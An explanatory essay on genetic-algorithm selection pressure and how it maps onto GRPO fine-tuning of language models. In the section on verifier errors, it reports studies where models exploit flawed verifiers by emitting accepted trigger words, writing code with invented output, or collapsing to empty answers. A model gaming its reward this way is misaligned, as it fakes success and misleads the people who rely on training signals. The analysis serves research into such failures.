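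The best individual can remain rarer during a short takeover than during a longer one. *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules* (Rudolph, 2000) derives exact average takeover times for schemes that replace one individual at a time. One scheme copies the better of two random individuals over the worst in the population, which is the same in expectation as Genitor with $c_0=2$. For 256 individuals, Rudolph's formula gives an average of 3.4 generations' worth of births, a little more than Goldberg and Deb's approximation. If the better of the two instead overwrites the other, the average is 6.1 generations. Yet averaged over the takeover, individuals other than the best make up about 80% of the population under the faster scheme and 50% under the slower one. Rudolph concludes that takeover time alone is a poor basis for choosing between schemes, but warns that the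 share of individuals other than the best is only a rough measure of variety.

### Selection intensity and sigma scaling

Takeover time describes a whole run. Selection intensity describes a single round, as the rise in mean fitness divided by the standard deviation of fitness before selection:

$$I = \frac{\bar f_{\text{after}}-\bar f}{\sigma}$$

Tobias Blickle and Lothar Thiele used this measure in the 1990s to compare the common selection schemes. When fitness is normally distributed, binary tournaments give an $I$ of $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, because the better of two random draws lies on average that many standard deviations above the mean, whatever the mean and standard deviation are.

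Under proportionate selection the new mean is $\bar f+\sigma^2/\bar f$, so the intensity is $\sigma/\bar f$. Selection stalls in the example with $f(x)=x$ because the standard deviation shrinks while the mean does not. The intensity starts at 0.58, about the same as for tournaments, and falls to 0.01 after 100 generations. Adding a positive constant to every fitness also lowers the intensity, since it raises the mean without changing the standard deviation.

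Researchers introduced sigma scaling to keep the pressure roughly constant during a run. Mitchell traces the method to work by Stephanie Forrest in 1985 and describes a later version by Reiko Tanese, in which an individual one standard deviation above the mean expects 1.5 offspring. As a formula, this is

$$\text{expected offspring} = 1+\frac{f-\bar f}{2\sigma}$$

Tanese reset negative values to 0.1, which gave very unfit individuals a small chance of reproducing. If no values need resetting, the selection intensity is exactly ½ for any distribution of fitness. Early in a run the standard deviation is large, so even the fittest individuals are only a few standard deviations above the mean and cannot produce most of the offspring. Late in a run the standard deviation is small, so minor differences in fitness affect selection again.

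A variant, sigma truncation, subtracts $\bar f-c\sigma$ from every fitness, replaces negative results with zero, and then applies proportionate selection. The constant $c$ is usually 2. If no result is negative, the mean of the new values is $c\sigma$, and dividing each value by this mean gives $1+(f-\bar f)/(c\sigma)$, which is Tanese's formula when $c=2$.

The fraction $(f-\bar f)/\sigma$ is the same calculation as spread scaling in GRPO, so sigma scaling is unaffected by the same shifts and rescalings. Fitness values of 1, 2, 3 and 10 give 0.58, 0.72, 0.86 and 1.85 expected offspring, where each number is one plus half the spread-scaled advantage. A genetic algorithm uses a single standard deviation for all the individuals that compete for places in the next generation, whereas GRPO computes a separate one for each prompt. Sigma scaling also needs a floor, because an individual cannot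 have a negative number of offspring, while an advantage can be negative.

Sigma scaling reduces the effect of an exceptional score. The individual with a fitness of 100 among 255 with a fitness of 1 is 16 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected number of offspring is 9, compared with 72 under proportionate selection. Ranking reduces this number further, to at most two. Mitchell notes that ranking also has a drawback, since it can matter that one individual is far fitter than its nearest competitor.

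### How much variety one round removes

Blickle and Thiele also defined the loss of diversity, the proportion of individuals that selection never picks. They estimated it at 25% for binary tournaments. *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* (Motoki, 2002) reports a loss of about 43% in simulated populations of 20 or 50, and proves that the exact value for a very large population is $\tfrac12(1-e^{-2})$, or 43.2%. The earlier estimate was too low because it treated the expected number of copies as the actual number, but a fit individual may by chance never enter a tournament.

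Much of the loss comes from random sampling rather than fitness. If every parent is drawn at random from the population, a given individual has about a $1/e$ chance of never being drawn, so about 37% of a large population disappears in one round. Selecting the fitter of two entrants raises the loss by only about six percentage points, to 43%. The loss is greater in larger tournaments, at about 50% for three entrants and 73% for ten.

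### Premature convergence and random drift

A successful genetic algorithm usually ends with a population of nearly identical good solutions. This is ordinary convergence, and the search no longer needs the variety it has lost. In premature convergence, the population loses its variety before it finds the best available solution or before that solution spreads. The two can look the same if we examine only the population, so to distinguish them we must know whether a better solution exists outside it. Takeover time can't distinguish them either because, as Goldberg and Deb point out, it measures how fast selection copies the best of a fixed set of individuals, while a real run must first assemble the best solution from parts.

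Populations also become uniform by chance, through random drift. If two individuals are equally fit, one may still have more offspring by luck, and over many generations one family line replaces all the others. Drift can cause premature convergence by removing a useful solution that selection was not acting against.

Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured drift by giving every individual the same fitness and counting the generations until all of them were identical. With roulette-wheel sampling, which draws each parent separately at random, a population of 100 took 205 generations on average. Populations of 200 and 400 took 394 and 818, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the population. Baker's stochastic universal sampling picks all the parents with one random number and a row of evenly spaced pointers.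 When all individuals are equally fit, it gives each of them exactly one copy, and the populations were still varied when the experiment stopped after 100,000 generations.

By these figures, drift under roulette-wheel sampling would make a population of 256 uniform in roughly 500 generations. Proportionate selection needed 1,419 generations in the earlier example, so the population would probably become uniform long before selection was complete, and it could settle on an individual that was merely close to the best. Goldberg and Deb's equations leave out chance, and their simulations agreed with the equations partly because the simulations used stochastic universal sampling. Binary tournaments finish in about ten generations, which leaves little time for drift. Even so, a single best individual has about a 13.5% chance of missing every tournament in the first generation and being lost.

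Selection schemes with the same expected result can differ greatly in noise. Gulayeva and colleagues tested linear ranking with $c_0=2$ in a population of 300, and found that drift took 1,195 generations to make the population uniform with stochastic universal sampling, but 448 with the roulette wheel. The way entrants are drawn also matters in tournaments. If each individual enters exactly two, a population of 100 takes about 396 generations to become uniform. The same kind of population took 175 with roulette-wheel sampling, which on equal fitness behaves like tournaments with unrestricted draws. Gulayeva and colleagues advise comparing schemes by their noise as well as their selection pressure. Goldberg and Deb's proof that ranking and binary tournaments are identical therefore applies only to their average behavior.

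In steady-state algorithms, the rule for which individuals are deleted can matter as much as the rule for which reproduce. Rudolph proved that if the better of two random individuals replaces a randomly chosen member of the population, the best individual is lost in almost half of all runs. Smith and Vavak, in *Replacement Strategies in Steady State Genetic Algorithms*, simulated a scheme that always deletes the oldest member. In a population of 100, the best individual took over in 91.6% of runs if it started as the youngest member, but in only 51.1% if its starting age was random. The usual remedy is elitism, which protects the best individual from deletion.

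### The case for high pressure

Whitley's paper on Genitor was subtitled "Why rank-based allocation of reproductive trials is best", and the algorithm performed well in Whitley's tests. Goldberg and Deb attribute this performance to a high growth rate and find no sign that replacing individuals one at a time is special in itself. They predict that larger tournaments or steeper ranking would do equally well at the same growth rate, but they did not test this.

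A high growth rate helps because crossover and mutation often destroy good combinations of bits. A combination still spreads if selection copies it faster than these operators break it. With a growth factor of 7.4, it can survive losing up to 86% of its copies in each generation, but with a factor of 2 it can survive losing only half. When the whole population is replaced in each generation, only selection preserves good solutions, and theorists have proved that below a minimum selection pressure such algorithms need exponential time on any function with a single optimum.

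High growth rates make premature convergence more likely. Goldberg and Deb suspect that this is why Whitley used very large populations, or several populations at once, on harder problems. Baker had recommended much weaker selection, with $c_0=1.1$, which lengthens the takeover of a population of 256 to about 111 generations. According to Mitchell, ranking can be slower to find very fit individuals, but in many cases the variety it preserves makes the search more successful. Rudolph similarly favors a slow takeover, provided that the best individual is safe, because the algorithm can then test more alternatives before they disappear.

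Selection pressure can change during a run. Boltzmann selection, for example, makes an individual's expected number of offspring proportional to $e^{f/T}$, where $f$ is its fitness, and gradually lowers the temperature $T$. At first nearly every individual has a reasonable chance of reproducing, and later the fittest dominate. Mitchell cites a small set of test problems on which this did better than proportionate selection, but considers it an open question which scheme to use for a given problem.

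### Finding two peaks

The clearest theoretical result against high pressure concerns TwoMax, a function with two equally high peaks. It scores a string of $L$ bits by how far its number of ones is from $L/2$, so the peaks are the string of all ones and the string of all zeros. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues, 2021) studies the task of finding both peaks. At each step, the algorithm copies one parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability $1/L$, adds this offspring to the population and removes the worst individual.

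In the first case analyzed, the algorithm chooses its parents uniformly at random. With probability approaching one as the problem grows, the population leaves one of the slopes and takes exponential time to get back to it. The theorem covers populations as large as any fixed power of $L$, so a bigger population does not prevent this. An earlier proof covered only populations smaller than about $L/\log L$.

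The proof shows that the population loses one of the two peaks early, while its members are still far from both. A random string has about $L/2$ ones, so nearly all individuals start in the valley between the peaks. The best individual typically leads the second best by almost the order of $\sqrt L$ bits, and its descendants fill the population before any other family can catch up. These descendants are all on the same slope, whichever one the best individual happened to start on, and they are soon so far up it that no plausible mutation leads back across the valley.

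Choosing parents at random still leaves selection pressure, because the algorithm removes the worst individual at every step. It closely resembles Genitor with $c_0=1$, in which a rare best class grows by a factor of 2.7 per generation. Corus and colleagues reduced the pressure further by always choosing the worst individual as the parent. They proved that, if the population is somewhat larger than $L$, the algorithm then finds both peaks with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast, in a time only slightly longer than $L$ times the population size. Leading individuals no longer multiply, because only the worst individual reproduces. The difference between the numbers of individuals on the two slopes changes like the score in a fair coin-tossing game that starts near zero, and in a population of this size, it is very unlikely that either side will die out before both peaks are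 found.

The paper's subtitle, "Why Inverse Rank-Based Allocation of Reproductive Trials is Best", reverses Whitley's, but the paper recommends something more moderate. If the worst individual is stuck on a minor peak, always choosing it as the parent wastes every birth until it escapes. Corus and colleagues therefore suggest inverse tournaments, which draw a few individuals at random and choose the least fit as the parent. In their experiments, inverse tournaments found both peaks of TwoMax and escaped from the lower peak when one slope was cut short. They proved that with uniform selection, the population ends up on the shortened slope about half the time.

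The result depends on elitism. Because the algorithm deletes only the worst individual, good solutions survive without having offspring, and parents can be chosen for other reasons. An algorithm that replaces the whole population in each generation would lose its best solutions under the same selection rule. TwoMax is also easy for a much simpler method, which improves a single string by mutation and restarts from a new random string when it reaches a peak. Corus and colleagues therefore added functions on which restarts fail, and inverse tournaments did well there too. They also tested standard instances of the multidimensional knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within several limits, and MaxSat, where the goal is to find the assignment of true and false that satisfies the most logical clauses. On both problems, inverse selection was more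 likely than uniform selection to find better solutions. On MaxSat, however, independent runs of a single string beat all the population methods.

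## How far a policy behaves like an evolving population

Spread scaling in GRPO and sigma scaling in a genetic algorithm use the same formula, but a genetic algorithm uses the result to copy individuals, while GRPO uses it to weight gradients. Results about takeover apply to fine-tuning only if weighted gradients change a policy's probabilities the way copying changes a population's shares. One kind of gradient step does this exactly, but the steps used in practice differ from it, and some of the results apply to them more closely than others.

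### From advantages to shares

The possible responses to a prompt fall into types, such as solutions that use the same method and reach the same answer. A type corresponds to a variant in a population, its probability $\pi_i$ to the variant's share of the population, and its average advantage $A_i$ to the variant's relative fitness. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses this mapping to analyse GRPO.

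An ordinary gradient step gains as much as possible for a given movement of the parameters. A natural-gradient step gains as much as possible for a given change in the probabilities, measured by the KL divergence from the policy just before the step (not from the frozen reference policy). The new probabilities $\pi'_i$ maximise

$$\sum_i \pi'_i A_i \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_i \pi'_i \ln\frac{\pi'_i}{\pi_i}$$

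where $\eta$ is the step size. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to one, gives

$$\pi'_i = \frac{\pi_i\,e^{\eta A_i}}{\sum_j \pi_j\,e^{\eta A_j}}$$

This is Boltzmann selection with temperature $1/\eta$. If $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta A_i}$ is close to $1+\eta A_i$, and the change in each probability is close to $\eta\,\pi_i(A_i-\bar A)$, where $\bar A$ is the policy's average advantage. In the limit of very small steps, this becomes

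$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(A_i-\bar A)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. Biologists call this the replicator equation. A type with an above-average advantage grows in proportion to its current share, and the others shrink.

Mean scaling makes the link to genetic algorithms exact. In a very large group its advantages are $(r_i-\bar r)/\bar r$, which average zero. Taking a full step of size 1 along the replicator equation then gives

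$$\pi'_i = \pi_i\left(1+\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\bar r}\right) = \pi_i\,\frac{r_i}{\bar r}$$

which is Holland's proportionate selection. In the same way, a step of size ½ with spread scaling is Tanese's sigma scaling, provided that no value falls below the floor. With 0/1 rewards, a unit step with mean scaling would remove every wrong response at once. Real training steps are far smaller, so many of them are needed to achieve what a genetic algorithm does in one generation.

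### How long a correct answer takes to spread

The following takeover calculation does not come from a published paper. It assumes a single prompt, 0/1 rewards, very large groups, no clipping or KL penalty, and a policy that follows the replicator equation. Let $p$ be the total share of correct responses. A correct response has an advantage of $1-p$ times the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers, so

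$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \text{gap}\times p(1-p)$$

The gaps found earlier give a growth rate of $p(1-p)$ for centring, $1-p$ for mean scaling and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for spread scaling. Integrating from a share of $1/n$ to $1-1/n$ gives the takeover times in the table. The last two columns are for groups of eight instead of very large groups, with the update averaged over all possible groups.

| Signal | Takeover time | $n$ = 1,000 | $n$ = 1,000,000 | $n$ = 1,000, $G$ = 8 | $n$ = 1,000,000, $G$ = 8 |
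|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | $2\ln(n-1)$ | 13.8 | 27.6 | 15.8 | 31.6 |
| Mean scaling | $\ln(n-1)$ | 6.9 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 15.5 |
| Spread scaling | $\pi-4\arcsin(1/\sqrt n)$ | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 11.1 |

With very large groups, spread scaling takes at most $\pi$ units of time, however rare the correct answer is at first. Mean scaling is faster at the start and raises the correct share from 1/1,000 to one half in 0.7 units. It then takes another 6.2 units to remove the remaining wrong answers, because its gap shrinks towards 1 as the pass rate rises.

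A higher learning rate shortens all of these times but does not change how they depend on $n$. For example, centring with a learning rate 4.6 times as high takes as long as spread scaling at $n$ = 1,000, but almost twice as long as spread scaling at $n$ = 1,000,000.

With spread scaling, the takeover time no longer has an upper limit when groups are small. With eight responses, the largest possible gap is about 3, so a rare correct answer can grow only exponentially, at a rate of about 2.6, and the takeover time again increases with the logarithm of $n$.

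These averages also hide long periods without a learning signal. If a prompt has a pass rate of 1/1,000, about 99.2% of its groups of eight contain no correct response and provide no learning signal. A run that visits each prompt twice has a 98% chance of never sampling a correct response to that prompt. No form of scaling can then help, and any improvement has to come from training on other prompts.

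A group can also produce an update but miss a rare correct method. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives how often this happens. If the pass rate is 50% and the method has a probability of 1%, then 49% of groups of two contain both right and wrong answers but not that method. The figure is 92% for groups of eight and 72% for groups of 32. The risk is greatest at intermediate sizes because small groups often produce no update, their answers being all right or all wrong, and large groups often include the method.

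Rad and colleagues compare the randomness of finite groups to genetic drift, with fluctuations that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt G$. The comparison is imperfect. A population of equally fit individuals still drifts towards uniformity, but a policy whose responses all earn the same reward gets no updates under a centred signal. A genetic algorithm also permanently loses a variant if none of its carriers reproduce, whereas a response type missing from a group keeps most of its probability.

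### When verifier errors change the winner

The replicator equation gives a simple prediction about imperfect verifiers. Suppose a verifier accepts correct responses at one rate (the true-positive rate) and wrong responses at another (the false-positive rate), and its errors are otherwise random. The expected reward of a correct response then exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$J = \text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate}$$

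Rad and colleagues conclude that correct responses take over if $J$ is positive, wrong ones take over if it is negative, and the policy only drifts if it is zero. As long as $J$ is positive, errors change the speed of training but not its eventual result.

Under centring, training speed is proportional to $J$. Under spread scaling, the verifier's errors also change the standard deviation that divides the advantages. If the verifier gets a quarter of all verdicts wrong, $J$ is 0.5. Training with spread scaling then runs at half its normal speed on a prompt with a 50% pass rate, and at a third of its normal speed on one with a 10% pass rate.

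Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using GRPO with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. They flipped the verifier's verdicts at random, ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
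|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction of learning in every setting. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was much faster than the formula suggests. Rad and colleagues point out that responses over the length limit scored zero, which adds false negatives and lowers the effective $J$.

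The two settings with $J$ = 0.3 should have been equivalent if only $J$ mattered, but the verifier that never rejects correct answers did worse. The standard deviation explains this better than the formulas for late training to which Rad and colleagues link the difference, since those formulas favour the verifier that did worse. For a prompt at the initial pass rate of 12.8%, groups of eight give an average update about 25% larger when the errors are false negatives.

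The prediction fails when the verifier's errors depend on what the response contains. Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct, 49% are ordinary mistakes, and 1% are wrong but include a phrase that the verifier always accepts. The verifier also accepts 90% of correct responses and no ordinary mistakes, so its false-positive rate is 2% and $J$ is 0.88. But responses with the phrase earn an average reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for correct ones, so they eventually outnumber the correct ones. Under centring, the two become equally common after about 39 units of time. By then nearly all the remaining wrong responses contain the phrase, and $J$ has fallen to about −0.1, which could not have been predicted from $J$ measured before training.

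Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure in arithmetic tasks in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Random verifier errors delayed training but had little effect on the final result. A verifier that rejected correct answers in one common format had a similar effect, because the models learned to use another format. When the verifier instead accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write code and invent its output. The resulting accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean verifier, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A response can open with "Certainly" and still be correct, but once nearly all responses do so, they all earn the full reward and training can no longer select among them.

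Chance can determine whether a policy finds such an error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a language model as the judge, in which five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly to empty responses.

Responses that exploit a systematic reward error do not always come to dominate a policy. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems with either their original tests, which some wrong programs pass, or a much larger set. After 400 steps, the original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other problems differed by only 0.20 points. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward stayed flat. This fits the replicator equation, since a wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one and so has no advantage over it. Responses that exploit an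 error come to dominate only if they earn more than correct ones, or earn the same and are much easier to learn.

### Ordinary gradients favour common responses

Fine-tuning normally uses ordinary gradients, not natural ones. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, a 2026 paper on diffusion language models, accordingly calls the replicator equation an idealised simplification. The difference is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number, or logit, per response type, where each probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare the two updates in this setting:

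$$\text{replicator: } \Delta z_i = \eta A_i \qquad\qquad \text{ordinary gradient: } \Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i A_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of type $i$, and the advantages average zero. The extra factor $\pi_i$ appears because training adjusts a type mainly when the policy samples it. Removing the factor means dividing by the probability of each sampled response. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this makes the updates noisier.

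With ordinary gradients, the best response can become less likely at first. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and probabilities of 1%, 59% and 40%. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.482 gives the best response the highest advantage, 0.518, so its probability grows fastest in proportional terms under the replicator equation. The ordinary gradient raises its logit by only 0.005 times the learning rate, compared with 0.19 times for the second-best response. The second-best response gains so much that the best one loses probability.

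In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that under continuous gradient ascent with fixed rewards, the share of every type with less than the highest reward goes to zero. They also prove that when two types are equally good, the ratio of the more common to the less common grows, whereas the replicator equation keeps it constant.

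Takeover times change much more. In a policy whose only parameter is the log-odds of a correct response, $dp/dt$ has a factor of $[p(1-p)]^2$ in place of $p(1-p)$. Going from 1/1,000 to 999/1,000 then takes about 2,026 units of time with centring, 1,013 with mean scaling and 126 with spread scaling. The three signals keep their order, but for rare answers the time now grows in proportion to $n$ for centring and mean scaling, and to $\sqrt n$ for spread scaling. The limit of $\pi$ therefore holds for natural gradients with very large groups and should not be expected in ordinary training.

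Hennes and colleagues show the practical effect in a game of matching pennies where the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. An ordinary policy gradient adapts slowly to the switch because the policy rarely plays tails by then. Fine-tuning against a fixed verifier has no such switch, but a correct method that starts out rare also grows slowly.

### One set of parameters for all prompts

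In the replicator equation, each prompt has its own population. In a language model, all the prompts share parameters, so a step that raises the pass rate on one prompt also changes the pass rate on others. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measure this by multiplying the gradients of the two pass rates:

$$\kappa(x,x') = \nabla_\theta p(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta p(x')$$

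A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient for prompt $x$ changes the pass rate on $x'$ by about $\eta\,\kappa(x,x')$. If $\kappa(x,x')$ is negative, a step that raises the pass rate on one prompt lowers it on the other.

Selection can therefore act on behaviours that span many prompts. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters with equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The two sets of questions differed only in their labels. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The character with the higher reward became more common, as the replicator equation predicts, but its reward on the training prompts gave no information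 about its behaviour on other prompts.

Sharing can also protect a model from bad rewards. In an experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed every verdict on 40% of the training questions. Taken separately, each of those questions has a $J$ of −1 and should teach the model to answer wrongly. But the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without any reversals. The average $J$ over all the questions was +0.2, and its sign correctly predicted the improvement. The average doesn't predict the outcome for every model, though. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions were reversed, even though the average $J$ was +0.4.

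### No recombination

Policy-gradient training has neither crossover nor mutation. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) relates gradient methods to asexual evolution, where offspring inherit a whole genome. Grimmer treats the parameters, not the responses, as the genome, and proves that stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates asexual evolution if a specific kind of random noise is added. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, needs both this noise and a change to its momentum term.

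The takeover equations leave out crossover and mutation, so the absence of both in a policy does not affect them. Sampling a response does not damage the policy that produced it, so strong selection is not needed to outpace the damage that crossover and mutation do in an evolving population. A policy can therefore keep a good response type under much weaker selection.

New response types have to come from the policy's own sampling. Rad and colleagues note that in their model, a type with zero probability can never appear. A language model gives almost every text some probability, but a response it would produce once in a billion samples is effectively absent. Shared parameters can help, because a step learned on one prompt can raise the negligible probability of a solution to another. This serves some of the same function as recombination, but the replicator equation for a single prompt does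 not describe it.

### The pull of the starting policy

The KL penalty adds a force that simple selection lacks. With natural gradients, it changes the replicator equation to

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \pi_i\left(A_i-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}}-c\right)$$

where $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty and $c$ is the average of the other two terms, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. A type that has become rarer than in the reference policy gets a boost, which grows without limit as the type approaches extinction.

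Biologists have a similar model, in which mutation continually restores lost variants. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses a version with the mutation term $\mu(\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}-\pi_i)$, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate. Mutation and the KL penalty both prevent any one type from taking over completely. Mutation adds a fixed inflow to every rare type, whereas the KL penalty multiplies the type's current share.

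The penalty does not change the direction of selection. Rad and colleagues prove that with the penalty, their model settles at a single intermediate pass rate, which is above the reference policy's pass rate if $J$ is positive and below it if $J$ is negative.

With centring and the standard penalty, verifier errors affect the final pass rate as well as the speed of training. The log-odds of a correct response end up $J/\beta$ above their value in the reference policy. In the earlier example, the reference policy had a pass rate of 10%, $\beta$ was 0.04, and a reward gap of 1 raised the pass rate to almost 100%. A verifier with $J$ = 0.1 raises the log-odds by only 2.5, so the pass rate stops at about 58% however long training continues.

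## Which prompts receive the pressure

The takeover calculations each covered a single prompt, but a training step adds up the updates from many prompts. The method of normalising rewards within each group therefore also determines how much each prompt counts in the total.

### Prompt weights and what they maximise

With 0/1 rewards, a prompt's average update is a weight times $\nabla_\theta p$. In very large groups, that weight is the advantage gap given earlier: 1 for centring, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for spread scaling and $1/p$ for mean scaling. The table gives each weight relative to its value at a pass rate of 50%.

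| Pass rate | Centring | Spread scaling, very large groups | Spread scaling, $G$ = 8 | Mean scaling, very large groups | Mean scaling, $G$ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 50 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 1 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences are much smaller in small groups, and they disappear in groups of two. A group of two produces an update only when one answer is right and the other is wrong, so the three forms differ only by a constant factor.

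The next table shows how much three possible improvements on a single prompt would add to the large-group objectives of centring ($p$), spread scaling ($2\arcsin\sqrt p$) and mean scaling ($\log p$).

| Change in pass rate | Gain in $p$ | Gain in $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | Gain in $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.693 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.100 | 0.201 | 0.182 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.010 |

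Under centring, raising the success rate on a medium prompt from 50% to 60% counts ten times as much as raising it on a hard prompt from 1% to 2%. Under spread scaling, it counts 2.4 times as much. Under mean scaling, the improvement on the hard prompt counts almost four times as much as the other. All three objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt every time, but how they weight prompts still matters because training stops before that point and prompts compete for the same parameters.

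### The size of a single group's update

The weights describe averages over many groups. Bay and Yearick derive the update from a single group. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct. Let $\bar g_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the correct responses and $\bar g_-$ the average over the wrong ones. Under spread scaling, the group's update is exactly

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) \;=\; \sigma\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-), \qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

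where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It may seem odd that dividing by $\sigma$ leaves an update proportional to $\sigma$. The reason is that centring alone gives $\sigma^2(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$, so the division removes only one of the two factors. The same calculation for mean scaling gives a multiplier of $1-k/G$.

With one correct response in eight, the multipliers are 0.11 for centring, 0.33 for spread scaling and 0.88 for mean scaling. With four correct, the multipliers are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. An evenly split group has the largest multiplier under both centring and spread scaling. Critics who say that spread scaling overweights very easy and very hard prompts are comparing it with centring.

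Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this shift for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, from Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate over 64 attempts at each problem. In very large groups, problems with a pass rate below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total update under centring and 24.7% under spread scaling. In a simulation with groups of eight, a common size, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, so most of the shift disappeared.

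Larger groups restore the pressure lost in small ones, but hard prompts need much larger groups. When rewards are scaled by their spread, a prompt with a 50% pass rate needs 11 responses to produce 95% of the update that a very large group would give. A prompt with a 10% pass rate needs 36, and one with a 5% pass rate needs 69.

### Silent groups

The main reason hard prompts lose weight in small groups is that most of their groups are silent. If responses are independent, all $G$ of them receive the same 0/1 reward with probability

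$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, the chance that all attempts have the same result is about 43% at a pass rate of 10%, 92% at 1% and less than 1% at 50%. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math this would happen in 59% of groups of four, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. For 11.2% of the problems, all 64 recorded attempts had the same result, so no group size would help on those data, although a few more attempts might have produced a different result for some of them.

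The average pass rate is not enough to predict how many groups will be silent, meaning entirely right or entirely wrong. If every prompt had a pass rate of 25%, about 32% of groups of four would be silent. In the training run that Nie and colleagues logged, the model started with an accuracy of about 25%, but 55% of the groups were entirely wrong and another 14.5% entirely right. They prove that variation in difficulty always increases the share of silent groups, because the probability that a group is silent is a convex function of the prompt's pass rate $p$. The share of entirely right groups also grows during training as the policy learns to answer more prompts reliably.

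The simplest option is to keep groups whose responses all received the same reward. These groups add nothing to the update, even though the trainer has spent compute generating their responses. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, discards them and samples more until every group in the batch contains responses with different rewards.

If the trainer replaces an unmixed group by drawing a new prompt at random, hard prompts still appear in the batch less often, and the relative weights stay the same. If it instead redraws responses to the same prompt until the group is mixed, it divides that prompt's average update by the chance of a mixed group. For groups of eight, this multiplies the weight of a prompt with a 1% pass rate by 13 and leaves the weight of a prompt with a 50% pass rate almost unchanged.

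Bay and Yearick compared the options in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with its own single parameter. After 150 steps, the average pass rate on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with spread scaling and 0.88 with centring. Redrawing silent groups was faster than either, but it took 3.5 times as many samples. Part of spread scaling's advantage may come from larger steps, since $\sigma$ is at most ½ and dividing by it at least doubles every update at the same learning rate.

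### Learning from groups that all fail

A fixed reference takes a different approach and lets silent groups teach. With the advantage $2r-1$, every response in an all-wrong group receives −1. Nie and colleagues prove that these groups contribute, on average, an update of

$$(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta p \;=\; \frac1G\,\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^G\big]$$

The expression in square brackets is pass@$G$, the probability that at least one of $G$ attempts succeeds. Penalising a group of failures therefore raises the chance of a success next time. With a 10% pass rate and groups of eight, all-wrong groups supply about a quarter of the prompt's average update.

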